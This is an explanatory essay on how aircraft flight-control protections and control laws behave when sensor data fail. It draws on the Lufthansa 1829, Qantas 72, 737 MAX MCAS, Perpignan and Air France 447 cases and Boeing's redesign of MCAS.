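The third vane was correct, but the computers use it only for comparison while they still accept the other two. As the aircraft descended, the true reading moved away from the frozen ones, and about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the computers rejected the good sensor.

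The protection lowers the nose until the measured angle comes down to the target, and a frozen reading never comes down. In simplified form, the computers respond to the difference

$$e = \alpha_{\text{demanded}} - \alpha_{\text{measured}}$$

With the sidestick released, the demanded angle is AlphaProt, so $e = 4.2 - 4.5 = -0.3$ and the nose keeps going down. With the stick fully back, the demanded angle is AlphaMax, a higher limit that was 5.8 degrees at the time, so $e = 5.8 - 4.5 = +1.3$ and the nose comes up. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back, but the descent rate still reached 4,000 feet per minute. The commander then took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

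AlphaMax also falls as speed increases. If it drops below the frozen reading, no position of the stick can make $e$ positive. Airbus later warned operators that even full backward stick might not stop the nose from dropping.

For nearly an hour the crew had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. Their handbook had no procedure that fitted, and the one relevant failure message named the third angle-of-attack sensor, which was the good one. Technicians on the ground, communicating by text message, first suggested switching off the third air data unit if necessary. The crew tried it, saw no change and switched it back on. The technicians later looked at the three angle readings and suggested that the other two vanes had frozen. The crew switched off the second air data unit, which left the computers with one accepted source. The flight controls dropped into a simpler mode without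 this protection, and the autopilot worked again.

The aircraft had automatically sent all three angles to the ground 48 minutes earlier, so the evidence was available for most of the incident. But a person had to compare the angles and suspect the two that agreed.

A month later Airbus published a procedure for switching off two of the three air data units, and EASA made it mandatory the next day. It was a blunt, provisional fix, because the crew disables the protection by cutting off the data it needs.

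### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward, and near a stall they made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, and it worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. FAA (2020), the regulator's summary of its review, lists the faults in the original design and the changes Boeing made.

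The original MCAS acted on one angle-of-attack sensor. On Lion Air 610, that sensor was misaligned by 21 degrees after a faulty repair, according to the Indonesian investigators' findings reported in HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The air data unit could detect a broken circuit, but it accepted a wrong angle as valid if the circuit was intact.

One activation moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so it lasted up to about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But releasing a switch reset MCAS, and if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later. Each new command moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position. If a pilot trimmed back, say, 2 degrees after each 2.5-degree command,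 the stabiliser would be 3 degrees further nose-down after six rounds. At some point, pulling on the column could no longer hold the nose up.

A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The captain had countered the stabiliser's movements more than 20 times, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA found from the flight recorders that neither crew could manage the stabiliser movements together with the other effects of a single failed sensor.

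Pilots could stop MCAS with two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim, and the crew of the Lion Air jet's previous flight had done so. The FAA took this as a sign that an average crew with no prior knowledge could handle the failure. This was weak evidence because that crew had help from a third pilot who was hitching a ride, according to HeraldNet. The flight manual and the training did not mention MCAS, and an alert for disagreeing sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that Boeing had also rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light.

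Boeing had assumed that crews would deal with an MCAS malfunction within three seconds. Its simulator tests also left out repeated activation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A single activation is much easier to handle, so the tests were little guide to what the Lion Air crew faced.

### How Boeing limited MCAS

Boeing kept the function and the angles at which it normally activates, and changed most of what surrounds them.

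MCAS now uses both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers disable MCAS and the related Speed Trim function for the rest of the flight, and a SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on. Both functions stay off even if the readings agree again. This is called latching, and it prevents an intermittent fault from switching them on and off.

For smaller differences, the computers take the middle of three numbers: the left angle, the right angle and the previous result. If the previous result is below the activation threshold, the middle number can rise above it only if both angles do. One false high reading therefore can't start MCAS, even if the error is too small for the 5.5-degree check to catch.

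If both sensors are wrong, the remaining protection is that MCAS can activate only once per event, by at most 2.5 degrees. It resets only after the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold, so a sensor that is stuck high cannot trigger it again. The pilots' trim switches can pause MCAS but no longer reset it.

The computers also limit the total stabiliser movement. They compare the stabiliser's position with where it was when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set value, they disable MCAS for the rest of the flight, at a point where the pilots can still keep the aircraft level with the column alone. The FAA doesn't expect this limit to be reached, given the other changes.

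In the new design, if the electronics detect that one sensor has failed, MCAS continues with the other, so it again relies on a single sensor. The FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. That estimate doesn't cover failures with a shared cause, but if the second sensor does go wrong, MCAS can still issue at most one 2.5-degree command. The limits on its authority apply even when a fault goes undetected, so they are a useful backup to checks that rely on detection.

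Switching MCAS off is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without it. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* describes both functions as good to have but unnecessary for flying the plane, and FAA testing confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour meets the rules with or without them. Switching off would not work for a safety layer that keeps an unstable machine upright.

### The A320 event of October 2025

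On 30 October 2025 an A320 descended without a command for several seconds before the autopilot corrected it. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) identifies it as a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025).

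EASA's emergency directive *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025) banned one version of the elevator aileron computer, which helps move the control surfaces. The worst outcome EASA foresaw was an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the airframe's strength. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025), the software fix essentially reversed a recent update and took a few hours at most, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. EASA's follow-up directive, *AD 2026-0134* (2026), calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor", so the cause is less settled than many headlines suggested.

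Comparing sensors doesn't help if the corruption happens inside the flight-control computer, because all three vanes can be right and agree while the command is still wrong. The system has to check the command itself.

Boeing's redesign includes a check of this kind. Each of the two flight-control computers calculates the stabiliser command and compares it with the command the other sends out. After a total of one second of disagreement, the computer that detected the problem takes over and blocks the other's commands. Both computers deliberately use the same sensor data for this comparison, so that a difference points to a computer fault. An aircraft needs both this check and the 5.5-degree check, because this one can't detect a bad sensor and the 5.5-degree check can't detect a bad computer.

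What a crew can do also depends on where the fault is. Switching off air data units, which worked for Lufthansa 1829, would not fix a corrupted computer. And when the weakness is in a software version, every aircraft with that version has it, which is why the fix had to reach thousands of aircraft within days.

Sensor faults and computer faults are not always easy to separate. On Qantas 72, the false angles also came from a processor, but it sat upstream of the comparison, so the flight-control computers had a chance to reject them. The ATSB considered whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had triggered that fault too, but found too little evidence to decide. Designers can more usefully classify faults by whether the corruption enters before or after the last check.

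### Authority, repetition and override

The A320's autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent within seconds, so its crew had little to override. The other cases differ a lot in how much the crew had to override.

| | Qantas 72 | Lufthansa 1829 | 737 MAX, original MCAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | 10° of elevator, then about 6° | Enough for a descent of 4,000 feet per minute | Up to 2.5° of stabiliser each time, with no limit on the total |
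| Repetition | Two pitch-downs in under three minutes | Continuous until the crew removed the protection | Again five seconds after each use of the trim switches |
| Override | Sidestick had no effect for about 2 to 3 seconds | Stick held more than halfway back for nearly an hour | Trim switches interrupted it, cutout switches stopped it |
| What the crew knew | Many alerts, none for the air data | A message naming the good sensor | No mention of MCAS in the manual or training |

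In principle, MCAS was the easiest of the three to stop. Both pilots had trim switches under their thumbs and cutout switches within reach, while the Qantas captain could do nothing for almost two seconds. Yet MCAS was the only one that caused deaths, and the main reason seems to be that it kept activating. Each override worked, so the problem looked solved until the nose went down again. Having to repeat an override every few seconds also takes attention the crew needs to work out what is wrong.

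The Qantas aircraft limited what its automatic protections could do near the ground. Below 500 feet, the high-angle protection acted only if the angle stayed too high for two seconds, and the computers rejected any sensor that was wrong for more than one second, so a spike from one sensor couldn't trigger it. The high-speed function was unavailable at approach speeds. When Airbus simulated the fault just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even when the crew did nothing. MCAS had no comparable restriction, and both MAX aircraft crashed shortly after takeoff.

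The simplest general limit is that the operator's ordinary controls should be stronger than everything the enforcer can do in total:

$$A_{\text{enforcer}} < A_{\text{operator}}$$

If this condition holds, operators can recover from a false intervention before anyone has diagnosed it. The redesigned MCAS meets the condition, but the A321's protection did not reliably do so, because at a high enough speed even full backward stick might not have been enough.

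But an enforcer that the pilot can always overpower can't stop a pilot who is mistakenly pulling the aircraft into a stall, and Airbus gave its protection final authority over the pilot for that situation. (The F-16 system that saved the unconscious student would still have worked if the pilot could overpower it, because nobody was pulling against it.) So the right amount of authority depends on whether the designers are more worried about the pilot's errors or the sensor's, and either choice leaves the other risk partly uncovered.

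### Does protection prevent more accidents than it causes?

Accident reports overrepresent false activations of envelope protection, because a false activation that injures people leads to a long investigation, while a correct one often ends with an ordinary landing.

Some correct activations do leave a record. In July 2012 the speed of an Air France A321 dropped on approach to Paris without the crew noticing, and the high-angle-of-attack protection triggered. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), a report by the French investigation bureau BEA, records no damage or injuries. We can't be certain that the protection prevented an accident, because the crew might have noticed in time without it, but this is the situation it is designed for.

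An accident near Perpignan in 2008 shows what can happen when the protection is missing. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water entered two of an A320's angle-of-attack sensors during rinsing and froze in flight three days later. Unaware of this, the crew slowed the aircraft for a low-speed check. It stalled, and all seven people on board died. Lufthansa 1829 had nearly the same fault, with two frozen vanes in agreement, but the frozen angle was too high for the aircraft's speed, so the protection acted without cause. Near Perpignan, the vanes couldn't register the rising angle as the aircraft slowed.

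The best available figure for the harm comes from the ATSB, which found that Qantas 72 was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340. It injured 119 people and killed none. Nobody has counted the stalls that the protection prevented, but preventing a single fatal one in that time would probably be enough to justify it. Given how often crews lose track of their speed, it seems likely that the protection prevented at least one.

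By the same calculation, the original MCAS did more harm than good. It made the control column heavier in manoeuvres that airliners rarely fly, but its repeated false activations contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing could not simply remove it, because the aircraft would not meet the handling rules without MCAS or something comparable.

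## How do aircraft flight controls step down when sensor data cannot be trusted?

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn stick movements into surface movements. The aircraft has several control laws, and when the sensors or computers that the usual one depends on fail, it switches to a simpler law that needs less data.

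The control laws also contain the protections that keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it stays controllable and intact. Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023) reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners, which have these protections. Those aircraft are newer in other ways too, so the protections probably don't account for the whole reduction, but losing them still deprives the crew of a valuable safeguard.

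### The Airbus sequence

In normal law, moving the sidestick forward or back commands a load factor, which is the wings' lift divided by the aircraft's weight. If the pilot releases the stick, the aircraft keeps its flight path. The computers also trim the aircraft by turning the horizontal stabiliser until the elevators no longer have to hold the nose up or down. Even with the stick at its stop, the aircraft won't bank beyond 67 degrees or pitch beyond 30 degrees up or 15 degrees down.

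The table mostly follows SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, which describes the A330.

| | Normal | Alternate 1 | Alternate 2 | Direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical triggers | None, this is the default | Lost flap or slat position sensors, some stabiliser faults | Two faulty air data or inertial units, both engines out | All three inertial units or all three primary computers lost |
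| Stick forward and back | Load factor | Load factor | Load factor | Elevator position |
| Stick sideways | Roll rate | Roll rate | Position of the roll surfaces | Position of the roll surfaces |
| Load factor limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bank limit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pitch attitude limit | Yes | Not in the original design | Not in the original design | No |
| Angle of attack | Firm limit below the stall | Nose-down push at low speed that the pilot can override, plus a stall warning | Same, or only the stall warning | Only the stall warning |
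| High speed | Automatic nose-up command | Weaker version | Weaker version or none | None |
| Automatic pitch trim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Displays | Green marks at the attitude limits, angle-of-attack limits on the speed scale | "ALTN LAW: PROT LOST", amber crosses at lost attitude limits, stall-warning speed on the scale | Same | Also "USE MAN PITCH TRIM" in amber |

The failures that trigger each law vary between aircraft types. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an A320 goes to direct law when it loses all three air data units, but an A330 can stay in alternate law after rejecting all three, as Air France 447 did. SKYbrary also lists a single faulty air data unit as a trigger for alternate 1, which is hard to reconcile with Airbus's statement that the normal-law protections survive any single system failure.

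The A330's flight-control computers normally use the median of three airspeed values. If one value strays too far from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers reject both and change to alternate 2. They also change to alternate 2 if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which can catch several probes icing up together even if their readings still match.

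### Why the protections go in steps

Flight controls step down in stages partly because a protection should be removed only when the data it needs are lost. The load factor limit relies on accelerometers, so it can keep working even if every airspeed probe fails. The angle-of-attack limit needs airspeed data as well as working vanes because the permitted angle depends on speed, as the crew of Lufthansa 1829 discovered. The weaker nose-down push in alternate law also uses airspeed, so it is little help when airspeed data are lost.

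The original sequence didn't follow this principle strictly. Bank and pitch attitude come from the inertial units, yet the failure of two air data units was enough to remove the limits on both. This is probably because a few fixed sets of protections are easier to test and teach. Five protections that could each be on or off would give 32 combinations, and pilots would have to know how the aircraft flies in each.

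Airbus has since restored some of the lost protection. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes a new pitch limit that works in alternate law when the flaps and slats are retracted. The upgrade also adds a spoken "BANK BANK" alert above 45 degrees of bank in laws without bank protection, so a warning partly replaces the lost automatic limit.

The steps also keep the aircraft flyable with very little equipment. Direct law needs only one flight-control computer. If a power failure temporarily disables all the computers, pilots can use the mechanical links to the rudder and stabiliser to hold the aircraft roughly level while they restart the computers.

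### Boeing's three modes

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers and four simpler electronic units that drive the control surfaces. SKYbrary describes normal, secondary and direct modes. In normal mode, the control column gets harder to move as the aircraft approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed the limit by applying more force. Airbus' normal law doesn't allow this.

In the Boeing 777's secondary mode, the primary computers use simplified calculations. The autopilot is unavailable, envelope protection is degraded or gone, and the elevator and rudder are more sensitive at some speeds. In direct mode, the pilot's commands bypass the primary computers. The aircraft handles much as it does in secondary mode, so most of the change comes with the first step, from normal to secondary. On an Airbus, the changes come in stages as the aircraft goes from normal to alternate to direct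 law.

A Boeing pilot may find it easier to adjust to losing the protections, because respecting the limits was always the pilot's job. I have no accident data to settle this, and suddenly losing the autopilot is a problem in either design. An airworthiness directive from the US Department of Transportation deals with 777s on which two pitch rate sensors had failed. The failures switched the flight computers to secondary mode and disconnected the autopilot, which could be dangerous during an automatic landing if the crew couldn't take over in time.

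A 777-300ER can also skip a step, going straight from normal mode to direct mode if all three primary computers reset. FAA (2004) describes a test flight on which one of these computers reset itself. Boeing then reproduced resets of one, two and all three computers in the laboratory, in takeoff and landing scenarios.

### Why some changes latch

Some changes of control law latch, as in the redesigned MCAS. Without latching, the stick could change its behaviour several times a minute. According to posts on a pilots' forum by roulishollandais and Calapine (2014), an Airbus can return to normal law only if the disagreement lasts less than 10 seconds. Forum posts are weak evidence, but these are consistent with 13 episodes of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s. Alternate law lasted for the rest of the flight in 12 of them and was temporary in the other. The longest continuous loss of valid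 airspeed in the group was 3 minutes 20 seconds.

Crews can spend hours in a degraded mode because of a fault that lasted a minute or two. The ATSB investigated an extreme example on a Boeing 787 flying from Melbourne to Singapore in December 2015. The airspeed was erratic for about 17 seconds, and the crew then had to fly by hand for the rest of the flight.

Boeing changed the software so that short airspeed dropouts are less likely to trigger secondary mode, according to *B788, en-route, north of Darwin NT Australia, 2015*. It also limited how quickly the column gets lighter when the measured airspeed drops. A light column is appropriate at low speed, because the elevators have less effect, but if the aircraft is actually flying fast, the pilot can easily pull too hard. Another directive from the US Department of Transportation warns 787 crews against abrupt control inputs after a sudden,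 unrealistic drop in airspeed. The false value may appear before the aircraft detects and announces the error, so the handling can change before the control mode does.

### Flying without airspeed

The oldest substitute for an airspeed reading is a known combination of pitch (nose angle) and thrust, which gives a predictable speed at a given weight and flap setting. For an A330 above 10,000 feet, the memorised settings are 5 degrees nose-up with climb thrust. They are meant to keep the aircraft safe until the crew can level off and look up more exact values in the handbook's tables. In the procedure Barthe (2007) describes in Airbus' safety magazine, the crew applies the memorised settings first, then levels off, then troubleshoots.

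The method needs good attitude and engine power readings and a rough idea of the weight. It needs no air data, except altitude for levelling off. According to Barthe's list of affected instruments, a blocked pitot probe (the forward-facing tube that measures airspeed) leaves altitude and vertical speed usable, but a blocked static port (the opening that measures the surrounding air pressure) corrupts them too.

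Getting crews to use the procedure is harder. In the 13 A330 and A340 episodes, neither the recorded data nor the crews' accounts showed anyone carrying out the memory items or the rest of it. All 13 aircraft still stayed inside their flight envelopes, so skipping the procedure was often harmless.

Airbus later offered a backup speed scale for use below 25,000 feet. Instead of a numerical airspeed, it shows coloured bands based on the angle of attack, which help the pilot fly neither too fast nor too slow. According to FlightGlobal, the same display replaces barometric altitude with GPS altitude and uses the radio altimeter near the ground.

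The newer digital backup speed does. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023) says that it has been available on all of the company's aircraft since 2021. It uses the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the load factor. The textbook lift equation shows how these produce a speed:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{2nW}{\rho_0 S\, C_L(\alpha)}}$$

Here $n$ is the load factor, $W$ the weight, $S$ the wing area and $\rho_0$ the air density at sea level. $C_L(\alpha)$ is the lift coefficient, which depends on the angle of attack and the flap setting. Using sea-level density gives roughly the speed an airspeed indicator would show, so the formula needs no pressure reading.

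If the weight used to calculate the backup speed is 4% too high, the calculated speed is only 2% too high. Errors in the angle of attack matter more. On the A330, a difference of 1 degree corresponds to about 5 knots on approach but about 25 knots in cruise. Airbus gives the accuracy of the digital backup speed as plus or minus 15 knots, which in cruise is equivalent to an angle error of 0.6 degrees. The display strikes through the last digit of the speed to remind the crew not to trust that digit. Pilots can also switch back to the ordinary speed reading, since most frozen probes recover.

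This calculation doesn't use the pitot probes, but it depends on the vanes, which ice can also affect. If the vanes froze, the calculated speed would stay almost constant while the aircraft slowed down. The engines may be a more independent source. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes a system that automatically rejects bad airspeed sensors, and says that engine data, which debris affects less, can also provide an airspeed.

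### Perpignan, November 2008

The A320 that crashed near Perpignan was on a check flight before its return from lease to Air New Zealand. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the BEA report, the crew began testing the angle-of-attack protection at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus' manual for such tests sets a minimum of about 10,000. Two of the three angle-of-attack vanes were frozen, so the protection couldn't trigger, but the captain pulled the stick all the way back and waited for it.

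The aircraft was still in normal law at this point. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), an account by two BEA investigators, adds that the frozen vanes also caused the display to show the markers for the protection at the wrong speeds. The control law shown to a crew therefore indicates only that the computers have not detected a reason to leave it, not that its protections work.

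When angle-of-attack protection activates, it normally stops the automatic trim. Because the vanes were frozen, the trim kept running as the aircraft slowed and moved the stabiliser to its nose-up stop.

The third vane still worked, and at 99 knots it set off the stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down. The aircraft rolled violently, at one point to 97 degrees, which made the measured airspeeds diverge. The computers treated the divergence as a failure of all three air data units and changed to direct law. This switched off the automatic trim while the stabiliser was still fully nose-up.

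According to *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008*, the displays showed "USE MAN PITCH TRIM", but neither the two pilots nor the third pilot observing them reacted, and nobody touched the trim wheel. The high thrust was also pushing the nose up, and the captain couldn't bring it down even with the stick fully forward. The nose rose past 50 degrees, the speed fell to 40 knots, and the aircraft went into the sea. The recording ended only 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

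The step-down didn't cause the stall, and we can't tell whether automatic trim would have moved the stabiliser back in time. But it gave the captain a new task during a loss of control, and it was the one he most needed to do. The message was good by the usual standards, since it was short and named the action, but its timing was terrible. The BEA recommended that EASA study how aircraft warn crews of such changes, or how crews learn to recognise them and work out the immediate consequences.

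### What changes all at once

The Airbus and Boeing sequences preserve control. Pilots flew the 787 and all 13 A330s and A340s safely in their degraded modes. My main concern is that so much can change at once. If ice blocks an A330's pitot probes in cruise, the crew can lose the autopilot, the angle-of-attack limit and the bank limit within seconds, while the stick starts to command the roll surfaces directly.

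The stall warning is meant to compensate for the lost limit, but its threshold also depends on speed data. It sounds at an angle of attack of about 4 degrees at Mach 0.8 and about 10 degrees at Mach 0.3. If no valid speed is available, the computers use the low-speed threshold, so in cruise the warning can come about 6 degrees too late. Once the computers have rejected all three air data units, the marker for the stall-warning speed also disappears from the speed scale.

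The crew has to work out most of this themselves. Airbus says that in alternate law the pilot must "keep in mind the limits of the aircraft". According to the guide by FlyByWire Simulations, which makes a simulated A320, "ALTN LAW: PROT LOST" can mean either reduced protections or none, and pilots have to check the status page to find out which.

Airbus' recent upgrades are designed to avoid the sudden handover. The autopilot used to disconnect when two of the three air data units failed, but on upgraded aircraft it can continue with one unit, which the computers check against the digital backup speed, or with the backup speed alone. With no airspeed at all and the flaps retracted, it can still hold level flight and a heading, while the automatic thrust targets the middle of the flight envelope. This seems clearly better than handing the aircraft to a startled crew at 35,000 feet. However,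 in some failures the autopilot flies on a speed calculated from the vanes, with no measured airspeed to check it against.

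## What did the crew of Air France 447 understand about the protections they had lost?

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its autopilot and its angle-of-attack limit within seconds of each other, most likely because ice crystals had blocked its pitot probes. One of the pilots read out the name of the new control law 11 seconds later. The aircraft still stalled and fell from 38,000 feet into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the last four minutes and 23 seconds from the flight recorders.

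The captain had just left for his rest period. The co-pilot in the right seat, who had 2,936 hours of experience, was flying. The co-pilot in the left seat, who had 6,547 hours, was monitoring him and dealing with failures.

| Time | Aircraft | Crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects, normal law changes to alternate law | Pilot flying takes over and pulls the stick back |
| 2:10:10 | Stall warning sounds briefly, twice | Other pilot asks "What is that?" |
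| 2:10:16 | Nose rising towards 11 degrees | Other pilot says "we've lost the speeds", then "alternate law protections" |
| 2:10:36 | Left airspeed valid again at 223 knots, altitude about 37,000 feet | Pilot flying has begun to lower the nose, but the aircraft is still climbing |
| 2:10:51 | Stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds | Pilot flying sets full thrust and pulls back |
| About 2:11:06 | All three airspeed displays agree, at 185 knots | Pilot flying keeps pulling |
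| 2:11:42 | Descending through about 35,000 feet, stall warning stops within seconds | Captain returns |
| About 2:12:17 | Angle of attack falls a little, stall warning returns | Pilot flying pushes forward |
| 2:14:28 | Impact | |

The original fault was short. BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), a note published with an interim report, gives 29 seconds of wrong airspeed on the left display and 54 seconds on the standby instrument. The recorder did not store the airspeed shown on the right display, which the pilot flying was using, but that reading was wrong for up to about a minute. While troubleshooting, the other pilot inadvertently prolonged the error by about 20 seconds by switching the right display to the standby probe just as the right-hand probe was clearing.

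So from about 2:11:06 the pilots had three airspeeds that were correct and agreed with each other, more than three minutes before impact. (The readings failed again when the captain returned, but by then the cause was the stall.)

The climb did the damage. In the BEA's simulation, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left if the pilot had left the stick alone, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed. Instead it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, which an airliner at that height can only do by trading speed for altitude. Ignoring drag and any spare thrust, a climb of height $h$ reduces the speed from $v_1$ to

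$$v_2 = \sqrt{v_1^2 - 2gh}$$

At Mach 0.8 and 35,000 feet, $v_1$ is about 237 m/s. A climb of 3,000 feet (914 m) reduces the aircraft's speed to 196 m/s, a loss of about 80 knots of true airspeed. Drag slowed the aircraft further, and for the first 18 seconds the engines produced less thrust than even level flight required.

### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

The stall warning was the main protection left against the pilots' own inputs, but it could only alert them and had no control over the aircraft. It went silent at the wrong time in two ways.

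The stall warning first cut out in the opening seconds of the emergency. It sounded for 0.9 seconds and then for 0.4 seconds, but according to the BEA's reconstruction it should have sounded for more than five seconds in total. All three speed measurements were probably too low at that moment, so the warning threshold rose to its low-speed value of about 10 degrees and the true angle of attack no longer exceeded it. The crew heard only brief bursts, which are easy to dismiss as a glitch.

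The computers treat an angle-of-attack reading as invalid if the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, because a vane needs enough airflow to line up with. If all three readings are invalid, the stall warning can't sound. This rule is sensible on a taxiway, where it prevents false alarms, but it caused the second and notorious silence at 2:11:45. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, with its wings meeting the air at more than 40 degrees, when the measured speeds dropped out and the warning stopped. The stall was by then far deeper than when the warning had started.

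A stall warning can only sound or stay silent. Airbus' logic kept it silent both when the angle of attack was safe and when the system couldn't determine the angle, and nothing in the cockpit distinguished the two. The warning sounded only when the system measured an angle that was too high.

The aircraft had enough information to do better. The last recorded values include a pitch of 16.2 degrees nose-up, a ground speed of 107 knots and a descent of 10,912 feet per minute, which is about 108 knots straight down. With no wind, and the wings nearly level, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch angle plus the angle of descent:

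$$\alpha \approx 16.2^\circ + \arctan\left(\frac{108}{107}\right) \approx 61^\circ$$

A 30-knot wind along the flight path would change this estimate by less than 10 degrees. The estimate is too coarse to monitor the cruise margin of about 1.5 degrees, but accurate enough to tell a deep stall from safe flight. A simpler fix would be to latch the stall warning, so that once it started in flight, only a valid reading of a safe angle of attack could stop it. But if a faulty vane started the warning and then failed completely, the crew would have to listen to it until someone found a way to cancel it.

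The stall warning did not respond consistently to the crew's stick inputs. When the pilot flying pushed forward at about 2:12:17, the angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning came back, so the right action did produce an alarm. This partly supports the account people often give of a perverse incentive, in which pushing the nose down brought the warning on and pulling it up made it stop. However, the warning restarted ten times after 2:11:45, and the BEA links two of those restarts to a nose-up input. This inconsistency may have been just as confusing as a warning that was always reversed.

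The inhibition of the stall warning didn't cause the stall. The warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before the second silence, and neither pilot had mentioned it. The inhibition probably did most harm to the captain, who came in at almost the moment the warning stopped and had to diagnose the situation while it kept starting and stopping. His chances were already poor; the BEA thinks that by about 2:12 only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation could perhaps have recovered.

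### The flight director came back

While the warning was sounding, the flight director was indicating the opposite response. The flight director draws two bars on the main display to show the pilot which way to steer, with the horizontal bar giving the pitch. Without two valid air data units, the bars disappear, but the function stays switched on, and the bars return automatically about a second after two sources agree again.

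Flight director bars can disappear and return with a different target. Before the failure, the bars guided the pilots to hold the cruising altitude. When they reappeared at 2:10:26, they were in vertical-speed mode with a target of 6,000 feet per minute upwards, roughly the aircraft's rate of climb at that moment. From 2:10:47 until 2:11:40 the target was 1,400 feet per minute upwards. The bars were therefore visible for almost the whole of the continuous stall warning, and they directed the pilots towards a nose-up attitude that the aircraft could no longer sustain. A small label on the display showed the new mode, but neither pilot read it out.

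The BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the flight director bars, perhaps believing that they would keep him at his cruising level. The aircraft's pitch was usually just above what the bars indicated, which suggests he was following them. But he had pulled the nose up before the bars changed mode, and for some of the time no bars were showing. The bars may therefore better explain why he kept the nose up than why he raised it.

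The unreliable airspeed procedure includes switching off the flight director for this reason. Nobody on Air France 447 called for that procedure.

### Knowing the name of the mode

Mode confusion can mean that an operator is wrong about which mode the system is in, or that they know the mode but misjudge what it does. The pilot in the left seat can be heard on the cockpit recording reading the mode aloud at 2:10:16, so he almost certainly knew which mode the system was in from then on. The BEA thinks the pilot flying, who was busy controlling the roll, may not have taken it in.

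The second mistake is harder to test. To understand the mode, the crew would have needed to know at least that the aircraft could now stall, which it cannot do in normal law, that a stall warning was therefore serious, and that in cruise an increase of only about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack would set it off.

The displays gave the crew little help in understanding which protections they had lost. The aircraft was in alternate 2B, a variant of alternate law that the computers use when they have rejected all three air data units. Only a small red flag beside the speed scale identified the variant, and the marker for the stall-warning speed had disappeared. The failure message gave a maximum speed (330 knots or Mach 0.82) but no minimum, so a pilot who read it quickly could reasonably conclude that the danger was flying too fast.

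There are signs that the pilot flying did conclude this. He reduced thrust shortly before the continuous stall warning. Almost a minute into it he said he had the impression "we have speed", pulled the thrust back to idle and later tried to extend the speedbrakes. Several other cues pointed the same way:

- The speed display included an arrow that predicted the speed ten seconds ahead. As the probe cleared, the jump in measured speed probably made the arrow show a strong acceleration.
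- The airframe was shaking, which is a symptom of a stall, but pilots had learned to associate shaking with excessive speed as well. Test pilots had never met high-speed shaking of this kind on an A330.
- In cruise, the red band for excessive speed sits about ten knots above the current speed on the display, while the lowest selectable speed is about thirty knots below.

This weakens the popular version of the mode-confusion story, in which the pilot pulled back because he trusted the computers to prevent a stall. If he feared an overspeed, he could have raised the nose to slow down, whatever he believed about stall protection. But he also set full thrust and held a pitch of around 12 degrees, which resembles the stall-warning drill for takeoff and would have been much less dangerous in normal law. The BEA raises the possibility that he shared a common belief that the aircraft couldn't stall,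 but nothing either pilot said confirms it.

I think the crew knew the name of the mode but probably never worked out its consequences. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot in the left seat read "alternate law" aloud as one item in a list of failures, while an alarm sounded and the aircraft climbed. He didn't mention the consequences, and they weren't in the message he was reading.

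### Would another crew have done the same?

The BEA's human-factors group asked whether a different crew would have responded the same way, a useful question because it separates weaknesses of the system from the errors of two people.

Other crews seem to have done much of what the Air France 447 crew did. Crews in the 13 earlier A330 and A340 episodes also didn't use the unreliable-airspeed procedure or switch off the flight director. In a wider set of 17 similar events, crews noticed the stall warning, and many considered it inconsistent with the situation.

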